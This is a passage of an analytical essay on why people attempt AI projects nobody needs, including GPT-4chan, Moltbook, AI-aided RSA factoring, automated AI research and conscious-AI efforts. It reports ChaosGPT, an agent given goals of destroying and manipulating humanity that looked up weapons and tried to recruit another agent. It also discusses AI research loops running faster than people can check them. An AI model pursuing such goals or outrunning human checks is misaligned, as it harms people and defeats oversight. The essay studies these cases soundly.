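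According to AI Business's *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a public condemnation that people from many large technology companies signed. Dustin Tran of Google also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but thought a mass letter against one independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", Analytics India Magazine reports in *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Hugging Face, the site where Kilcher had shared the model, blocked further downloads. By 13 June somebody had uploaded a copy, *gpt4chan_model_float16* (2022), to the Internet Archive, so Kilcher could no longer withdraw the model.

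### ChaosGPT and Moltbook

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer took Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 break a goal into steps and carry them out, and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The programmer called it ChaosGPT and posted videos of it at work.

ChaosGPT looked up the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet Union's largest hydrogen bomb and tweeted about it. It also tried to recruit a second AI agent, which declined. Twitter later suspended its account. The programmer probably paid little to use GPT-4 and does not seem to have given a reason for building it. Anonymity makes personal fame a less likely motive, though thousands of people followed the account and its maker could have enjoyed the attention in private.

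ChaosGPT failed, as its programmer presumably expected. Whether the project was harmless depends on how sure anyone could have been that it would fail. GPT-4 had been out for only three weeks, and few people had experience letting it act on its own. Giving the same instructions to a much more capable agent could be dangerous, and would cost about the same.

A larger public experiment began in January 2026, when the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Schlicht said he wanted his AI assistant to do something more ambitious than answer emails, and he had it write the site's code. Within days Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz then found that anyone could access its database, including the keys needed to impersonate every agent on the site. They also found that only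 about 17,000 people were behind the agents.

Meta bought Moltbook that March. The purchase shows how quickly a project started idly can acquire a purpose, but it also makes the original motive harder to judge, since an entrepreneur may have had a sale in mind from the start.

### Two factoring records in sixteen days

RSA is a widely used encryption method. Each public key contains a number made by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who can work out the primes can read the messages. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them, which helped people judge how long a key had to be. The company later ended the contest, explaining that the industry now had "a considerably more advanced understanding" of the subject, according to the Scientific American report *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*.

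People kept factoring the numbers anyway. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, which is 829 bits long. Schneier (2020) reports in *RSA-250 Factored* that the work would have taken a single processor core roughly 2,700 years. The team used tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted on X a 130-digit factor of the 862-bit number RSA-260. He joked that he had used pencil and paper, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* at first reported that he had apparently not used AI. Six days later Lu published a technical account. According to kjfriedo's summary in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260*, Cognition's Devin agents had helped him rewrite existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), tune it and organise the calculation. The method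 was old, but the new code made its most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known version. The main computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000 at market prices. Lu ran it on spare capacity that Cognition could not use for anything else.

The factoring record had risen by 33 bits in six years. Just 16 days after RSA-260 was factored, Stephen Weis of Anthropic raised the record by another 34 bits by factoring RSA-896 with Claude, also on idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

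Weis's note, *RSA-896* (2026), is a single sentence giving the number and its two factors, and contains no reason for the work. Lu's history suggests one. In 2019 he found a factor of a number more than 25 million digits long, and an online leaderboard still lists it. Neither man could win a prize from the old contest. Their employers could benefit, since Cognition sells Devin and Anthropic sells Claude, and a world record is good advertising for both, but only because other people admire the feat.

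Someone has also factored RSA-270, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). At 895 bits, it is one bit shorter than Weis's number, RSA-896. If it was factored after RSA-896, as seems likely, cryptographers learned almost nothing new from the result about which keys are safe.

### Hobbyists whose puzzle got too easy

Companies rarely publish the source code of their video games, so hobbyists reconstruct it. In "matching decompilation", they study the machine instructions in the finished game and write new code until it compiles to the same instructions in the same order. The programmer Simon Willison describes how one hobbyist reconstructed *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game, much faster after starting to use Claude Opus 4.5.

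Volunteers used to spend years decompiling one game. In *Show HN*, a hobbyist who posts as jackpriceburns says he took up decompiling with no experience because he loved *Star Fox Adventures* as a child, and then built a free course to teach others. The finished code has some use, since it lets people run old games on new machines and modify them. The companies that own the games may object, but the work puts nobody in physical danger.

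On 15 October 2026 the hobbyists' site decomp.dev, which displayed the progress of many projects, announced that it was closing, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media. Faster tools should have pleased everyone if people had wanted only the finished code, so the closure suggests that many cared at least as much about solving the puzzle with others and the respect they earned for it. But this was only one site's decision, and some hobbyists were glad of the help.

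### Did the use come before the project?

Defenders of such work say it is useful even if nobody asked for it. They argue that factoring records show which encryption keys are unsafe, and that a stunt like ChaosGPT exposes weak safeguards before criminals find them. Both claims can be true even if people did the work for other reasons.

Factoring the RSA challenge numbers once helped test encryption, but that use had mostly ended by 2026. Their publisher had long since retired them for that purpose, and standard formulas could estimate a key's strength without a new factoring record. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, calculates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher, for which American standards set a minimum of 112 bits. Security experts had been telling people for years to abandon even 1024-bit keys, which TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures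 without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes as deprecated. The keys most people rely on today have 2048 bits, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that they are about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.

Still, the records did show what an attack would cost, and a demonstration may persuade people who have ignored a formula for a decade. Before September, a security manager with old equipment could have assumed that only a government could break a 1024-bit key. Weis said afterwards that many organisations with data-centre GPUs could now do it. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to lower the cost further.

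Willison (2026) quotes a broader defence from the cryptographer Matthew Green. Green argues that this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because experts are now choosing the encryption standards that will replace RSA. Weaknesses found now will do far less damage than ones found after everyone has adopted the new standards. This is a strong argument for attacking the candidate standards, but it gives little reason to factor another number from 1991.

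Other people who factor numbers state their motives more openly. In *Quadratic sieve*, Lawrence used code from OpenAI's Codex to see how large a number he could factor in about a minute on a home graphics card. He called the project "a good excuse" to explore an interesting algorithm and find out what an AI agent could do.

We can judge a stunt partly by whether the builder did the work that its supposed use required. Someone who wanted to test GPT-4's safeguards would have recorded which instructions it refused, varied them and sent the results to OpenAI. ChaosGPT's maker posted videos instead. Someone studying how bots affect a forum would have planned what to measure and sought approval, which Kilcher did not do. His project did produce one odd finding, which is that GPT-4chan beat both GPT-J and GPT-3 on a well-known test of whether language models tell the truth. We learn more about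 the test than about 4chan from that result, and Kilcher could hardly have built the model to discover it.

The Brown students' project does better on this check. The students said that others could build on their work, and they released the model and the collection of web pages they had trained it on. Many researchers have since used that collection. The students may also have enjoyed proving OpenAI wrong.

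### When trying costs almost nothing

People will generally attempt a project if they expect the benefits to outweigh the money and effort it takes. Those benefits include satisfying their curiosity and getting credit, as well as having something useful. Curiosity and credit are seldom enough to justify an expensive project, so the builder needs a use that somebody will pay for. As projects get cheaper, curiosity and credit can be enough by themselves.

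The GPT-2 copies show how quickly this can happen. In 2019 the computing for a copy cost about $50,000. In July 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size for $672. (Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, mentions around $20, but that is probably for the smallest version.) Suppose the fun of the project and the admiration of friends are worth $1,000 to a student. In 2019 the student would have needed other reasons worth about $49,000 to justify the cost, but by 2024 would have needed none.

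The cost that matters is the one the person deciding has to pay, which can be far below the full cost. Leahy spent less than €1,000 because Google lent him the chips, and Lu's calculation used GPUs that would otherwise have sat idle. Neither had to convince a funder that the result was worth the full price. Funders are often the first people to ask what a project is for, so people who don't need funding can start without answering that question.

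People build AI projects that nobody needs only when the work is already cheap. Training a frontier model still costs so much that companies need investors who expect a return, whatever their researchers find interesting. Kilcher's prank was cheap because EleutherAI had already trained GPT-J, and ChaosGPT was cheap because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. Projects with no purpose tend to appear later, after somebody with more money has trained the model they use.

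Falling costs also weaken prestige as a motive. In 2019 an undergraduate could get an hour with OpenAI's researchers by copying GPT-2, but doing so would impress nobody today. The game hobbyists lost much of their satisfaction once agents could do the same work. Prestige therefore draws people mainly to the first few attempts, when something is newly possible but still difficult. Curiosity can last longer, especially if each new model might behave differently.

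These cases can't show how often idle projects cause trouble, because hardly anyone hears about the ones that fail or do no harm. Someone who doesn't finish a factorisation has no result to post, and a video of an agent getting stuck is dull. Leahy's weak copy would probably be unknown too if he had tested it properly before announcing it.

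## Can we predict which AI projects will be attempted?

A forecaster would ideally start with how often people leave a tempting technology alone, but nobody has a good count because unbuilt technologies leave little trace. Researchers have instead collected examples of restraint and records of abandoned AI systems. These support some rough forecasts of what people will attempt, which is a separate question from what will work.

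### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of downsides that would not directly affect them. These downsides can be ethical concerns, risks to people who have no recourse, or risks that the decision-maker doesn't believe in. For example, a company may hold back from something it considers safe if everyone else finds it outrageous.

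Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has investigated three cases. The table gives the estimates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Who held back | Value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
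| Human challenge trials of vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone |

One form of geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the benefits could be about a thousand times the cost. The countries that would gain most say there hasn't been enough research on whether it is feasible and safe. But climate scientists and activists have blocked much of that research, partly because nobody has shown that it is safe.

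Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply because fewer were built, so nuclear power stayed expensive. Researchers can find out quickly whether a vaccine works by deliberately infecting volunteers in a human challenge trial, but nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. An ethics board gets blamed if a volunteer dies but gets little credit if a vaccine arrives a month early.

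AI Impacts mainly concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its standing in medicine as well as a fine. An oil executive who paid to spray the upper atmosphere "sounds like a Bond movie villain". In a young field, a few prestigious scientists may largely decide what is acceptable.

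These cases are weaker examples of resisted temptation than the sums suggest. The world would have gained from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have, since it could sell its vaccine just as well a month later. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who could collect the value the biggest reason for doubt. Many people who voted against nuclear power also feared an accident near their own homes, which is not concern for distant strangers. The estimates are also rough. The table puts the lives lost because there was no COVID-19 challenge trial at 100,000 or more, while the summary of the same research mentions "many thousands".

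The method is a bigger problem. The group looked for cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for technologies that someone had resisted, so its list doesn't show how often people resist a tempting technology. It also can't show that taboos caused the resistance, because nobody has checked how many technologies went ahead despite a taboo.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose list of abandoned technologies has the same weakness, argues that people also make the opposite error and overlook restraint, because it leaves few records. In one example, which he gives on Verfassungsblog, investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

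Maas and AI Impacts both doubt that AI will be easy to restrain. Technologies have been easier to restrain when they took a long time to build and made no money along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they work on the next. Many researchers have already committed their careers to AI, whereas the taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was tiny. A data centre training a dangerous model may also look the same as one updating a search engine, whereas the construction of a nuclear power station is easy to see.

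### What stops ordinary AI projects

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied AI systems that organisations had dropped or decided not to build. They searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". Among 2,109 entries, they found 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to the decision in 81 cases. In 77 cases, or 85%, the system was already in use when its owners dropped it. Only about 5% were abandoned as proposals.

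Ethics was bound to look important in these cases, because people add a system to such a database when it has caused or threatened harm. Such databases miss projects that were quietly dropped during planning, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who design, build or oversee AI systems. Twenty-eight of them described 17 relevant cases: 12 systems their organisations had abandoned, and 5 that went ahead although the respondents thought they should have been abandoned.

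Respondents could give several reasons for each case. They cited development problems, such as unsuitable data or a model that performed badly, in 14 of the 17 cases. They cited a shortage of money, time, computing power or expertise in 9, ethical concerns in 3 and legal concerns in 1. The three systems that raised ethical concerns were all abandoned, but each also had development problems, so no respondent described a system stopped by ethical concerns alone.

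In one of the five cases that went ahead, a respondent had warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent facts, but the client still wanted an AI solution.

Seventeen cases from 28 volunteers can't give reliable percentages. Most of the systems were mundane, such as fraud detectors and tools for summarising notifications, so their builders may have had few ethical concerns to report. The survey is still a useful corrective to the database because it includes projects that were abandoned before the public heard of them. If more projects are abandoned because they are too difficult than because of ethical concerns, better tools will revive many of them even if developers remain just as scrupulous.

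The reasons organisations give for abandoning a system can also hide other reasons. Critics had said that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, spread misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Abandoned systems often return, so a forecast that nobody will attempt a project needs an end date. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but carried on in Pittsburgh, and several survey respondents expected their organisations to try again with more time or staff.

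### It takes only one team

Even if most teams hold back, one may not. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any one person could do something that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for the world, but each judges separately whether the benefits outweigh the harm, and their judgements differ by chance. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the average one, and a person who overestimates the benefits badly enough will go ahead even if everyone else holds back.

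Suppose a project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good idea. If five people judge it independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 58%.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

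If each of *n* teams independently goes ahead with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10% each, that is 41% for 5 teams and more than 99% for 50. Motives affect this chance only by changing *p*. The gene-editing scientist He Jiankui, for example, wanted fame as well as a good result, and a wish for fame makes *p* larger.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become more cautious as the number of others who could act increases. In one version of their model, each of four people should go ahead only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. A majority vote would also work, and letting the tallest person decide would work nearly as well, because the decision would then depend on one judgement instead of many. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science has moved in the opposite direction since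 the Enlightenment, because it now rewards originality and being first.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends lone action, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Whether lone action is good matters a great deal for deciding how people should behave, but less for predicting what they will do, since the chance that somebody acts is the same whether acting is wise or foolish.

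### Teams that watch one another

The formula assumes that each team decides independently, which scientists rarely do. They read the same papers, train in the same laboratories and care about the same people's opinions.

Suppose a field has a taboo against a project, and the taboo has a 90% chance of holding. Each team has a 1% chance of going ahead if the taboo holds and a 91% chance if it breaks. A single team's overall chance is 10%, but the chance that at least one team goes ahead is much lower than if each team independently had a 10% chance.

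| Number of teams | Chance of an attempt if teams decide independently | Chance of an attempt if teams share a taboo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 14% |
| 20 | 88% | 26% |
| 50 | 99% | 46% |

Shared norms also make attempts cluster. When five teams decide independently and at least one goes ahead, an average of 1.2 do. The average rises to 3.5 if the teams share the taboo, because attempts then usually happen because the taboo has broken for everyone.

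Research on geoengineering followed roughly this pattern. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. It is unlikely that so many scientists changed their minds independently. Norms also explain how the moratorium on recombinant DNA held while the number of laboratories able to do the work grew fast.

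Excitement links teams' decisions in the same way, but it also makes each team more likely to attempt the project. When a respected researcher starts a company, others take it as a sign that the idea might work, and investors who missed the first company look for a second. Fifty start-ups may then reflect only a handful of separate judgements, and if those judgements are wrong, all fifty start-ups will be too.

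A taboo may not deter everyone. An anonymous hobbyist with no reputation in the field may not know about it, or may enjoy breaking it. In the example, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 teams makes an attempt even while the taboo holds.

### Seven things to check

The cases from physics, biology and AI suggest seven predictors of whether someone will attempt a project.

| Predictor | An attempt is more likely if | Example |
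|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Capable people believe it can be done and can see a next step | Physicists worked for years on a hydrogen bomb design that would have failed |
| Cost | The person who decides pays little | Students copied GPT-2 with computing that Google provided |
| Able teams | Many could do it without anyone's help, and they decide separately | He Jiankui went ahead although most scientists he consulted had doubts |
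| Credit for being first | Peers or the public will admire the winner | Biologists raced more often for proteins likely to attract citations |
| A respectable purpose | Builders can name a use that funders will accept | Virologists said their bird flu work would help surveillance |
| Who bears the harm | It falls on strangers, or comes much later | Los Alamos scientists never expected their bomb to fall on them |
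| Detection | Nobody who objects can both see the work and stop it | About sixty outsiders knew or suspected what He was doing, and none made it public |

Cost largely determines how much the other predictors matter. Only a few organisations can attempt an expensive project, and opponents can campaign against its funding, as they did with the American supersonic airliner. People can attempt a cheap project without a respectable purpose, and persuading 49 out of 50 of them to refrain may not prevent it, because the remaining person can still go ahead.

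A respectable purpose is less informative than it seems, because people can find one for almost any project. A forecaster learns more when a project lacks one. The effect of detection depends on what the builder wants. Someone working for credit can hide the attempt but must eventually reveal the result to get that credit, while a company that only wants to use the result can keep it hidden indefinitely.

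The evidence is weakest for the idea that researchers hold back when they could be harmed themselves. Researchers stopped work towards mirror life, which fits this idea because mirror life could harm everyone, including them. But biologists have also mostly refused to create gene-edited babies, even though the babies would bear the risk.

The cases are too few to assign numerical weights to the predictors. The predictors also come from the cases they are supposed to explain, so their fit with those cases proves little. A fairer test is to apply them to projects whose outcome is still open and to state beforehand what would count as a wrong prediction.

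### Fully automated AI research

A fully automated AI researcher would choose a question, design and run the experiments, and build what it learned into the next model. If each new model did this for its successor, the result would be recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Many safety researchers fear that AI would then improve faster than people could check it.

Companies are already trying to automate AI research. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that Altman had set two goals for OpenAI: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and by 2028 a "legitimate AI researcher" that could handle whole projects. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its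 human researchers worked. It gave March 2028 as the date for the second goal, and admitted that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way".

The Chinese business site Huxiu estimates in *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026) that investors put more than $3 billion into RSI start-ups in six months. These start-ups include Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a main developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include a former research director at Meta. In China, young academics have founded several such companies, and Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent are exploring RSI too. Discovery Loop, run by the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, has raised $1.2 billion and says its founding team of 43 has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August (EconoTimes, *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*,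 2026).

Most of the predictors suggested that the project would be attempted. Investors and peers reward whoever succeeds first, and outsiders can't easily tell which work in a data centre is improving the next model. Two predictors suggested otherwise: the harm could fall on everybody, including the builders, and the work is very expensive. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reports that Recursive committed about two-thirds of the $650 million it had raised to a single contract for computing power, which the company called the smallest such deal it would sign. Hobbyists can't afford that, but the expense doesn't rule the project out, because investors are plainly willing to pay.

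The respectable purpose here is safety, which is unusual. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on keeping AI under control. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks the need for defensive systems is the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. Kahn calls this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't quite circular if rivals or criminals will have such AI anyway. But safety is an exceptionally durable purpose for this work, because the danger that justifies the work grows as it succeeds.

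The unilateralist's curse explains less here than one might expect. Richard Socher, the head of Recursive, fits the description of the optimist who would go ahead while everyone else hesitated. *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him dismissing "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios that are sometimes now disguised as research". Pachocki takes the dangers seriously, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, yet his company is also building an automated researcher. Since both the worried and the unworried are going ahead, differences in their estimates of the risk can't be what decides whether such a project is attempted.

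Restricting one project may also just shift the effort to another. In August 2026, OpenAI limited where staff could run its Astra model after early signs that it could be dangerous in cyberattacks. The following week, the computing power its researchers used for one kind of experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Some of that work may have been safer, so the restriction may still have reduced risk. But to tell whether a pause on one model slows research in general, we need to know where the computing power goes.

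The attempts began before the end of 2026, so predicting them now would not be a real test. We don't yet know whether a company will take people out of the process. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale or pause a system. The predictors imply that by the end of 2028 at least one company will try to run the whole cycle, from choosing the question to training the successor, without a person approving each step. If no company tries this, the forecast will be wrong, but that would be little evidence of restraint unless companies had systems good enough to try it.

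Predicting whether and when the attempts will succeed requires other evidence, because the number of rivals, the prizes on offer and the respectability of the purpose would have been much the same whether the problem was nearly solved or decades from a solution. OpenAI's agents still needed at least one human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, and planning made up a tiny share of their output. 虎嗅网 wrote in October that no company had yet closed the loop. But by its own measure OpenAI met its 2026 goal on schedule, and success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July.

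### AI that is built to feel

A conscious AI would have experiences of its own, perhaps including pleasure and pain. It is a useful second case because it has much less commercial appeal. Most companies want AI that works, and a system that minds being switched off would cause them problems.

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, leads a team trying to build an artificial agent that can feel. In PRISM's *Engineering Consciousness*, a podcast interview, he argues that the most basic form of consciousness is feeling, which lets an animal sense how well it is meeting its needs. Children born without a cortex still giggle when tickled, so he looks for the source of feeling in the brainstem. If he is right, an artificial agent should begin to feel once it has to balance several needs of its own to continue existing.

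The agent from Solms's team, which is not a language model, has three needs and moves around a simple grid, where the resources that meet those needs shift with four "seasons". To find out whether it feels anything, the team wants to adapt an experiment with zebrafish. The fish came to prefer the part of a tank where researchers had given them drugs such as cocaine, which have no nutritional value. If the agent similarly sought something useless to it, that would be some evidence that it was acting on a feeling. Solms wants other experts to agree on the tests in advance so that nobody can change the standard afterwards.

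He is one of the people in AI who come closest to building something without needing the finished product. Asked what benefits conscious agents would bring, he said that the fundamental one was scientific and that he found it quite difficult to see others. Putting such an agent to work sounded to him like slavery. He cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote on his blackboard that he did not understand what he could not create. On this view, as with the hydrogen bomb, finding out whether a conscious agent is possible means building one.

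Solms also believes that "if it can be done, it will be done", and that pure scientists like his team should do it first. His institute's bioethicists were terrified when the team explained its early work, which astonished him because the agent was so simple. Asked whether they had calmed down since, Solms replied, "No, we've become more careful about who we speak to." He added that university ethics committees still govern the work, and he wants rules to protect artificial agents that might suffer. But his answer shows that detection is a weak safeguard when builders decide how much to tell the people who might object.

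Other people are also trying to build conscious machines. Suzanne Gildert, who had already co-founded two robotics companies, launched Nirvanic Consciousness Technologies in 2024, according to Kowatek's *The race toward conscious, sentient AI* (2025). *Technology and Consciousness* (Rushby and Sanchez, 2018), a report on workshops held in 2017, reviewed several earlier attempts. Researchers can also earn ordinary academic credit for work on the subject. *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) is a doctoral thesis in computer science from the Australian National University.

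Attempting an AI project can cost very little. Dakota Stewart, interviewed by TechBuzz (2026), says that his program Oracle AI is the world's first conscious AI platform. In *Building a Conscious AI Startup*, Stewart (2026) writes that he started it as a side project on a single server and built it without venture capital, a research laboratory or a team of PhDs. His word is poor evidence that the program is conscious, because he is selling it, but good evidence that someone with a server and an idea can make the attempt.

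Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* gives reasons to doubt that current kinds of AI could be conscious, and suggests that a conscious artefact might have to be much more like a living thing. If Seth is right, Stewart's attempt and probably Solms's will fail, but neither man had to be right about consciousness to start. Expert doubt reduces attempts only if the builders share it or need money from someone who does.

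If an attempt to build conscious AI did succeed, the system itself might be the first to suffer, and nobody would be obliged to listen to its complaints. Success would also be hard to confirm because, as Solms points out, nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, so even his tests would give only indirect evidence. A forecaster can therefore count attempts much more confidently than successes.

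The predictors imply that these projects will remain numerous but small. They are cheap and interesting and could bring fame, but they lack a use that would persuade an investor to spend what Recursive is spending. This forecast would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, a government or a frontier AI company publicly committed a billion dollars to building a conscious system. That could happen if somebody found a use for one. Solms's interviewer, Calum Chace, suggested that a conscious superintelligence might be safer because it would understand suffering. Solms was unconvinced, given how people treat each other and other animals. But if a large funder came to believe Chace's argument, conscious AI would have the same respectable purpose as automated research.

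Solms expects his agent to pass some of the critical tests within about three to five years. If it doesn't, he would conclude that his team had taken a wrong turn.

A call for a moratorium would be a good test of how much shared norms matter. Suppose most consciousness researchers agreed to stop trying to build conscious machines, as biologists did with recombinant DNA in 1974. Most university teams would probably comply, because they answer to ethics committees and funders and have reputations to protect. A hobbyist like Stewart has none of these constraints and would probably continue. Norms would be stronger than the predictors suggest if hobbyists stopped too, and weaker if university teams openly continued.
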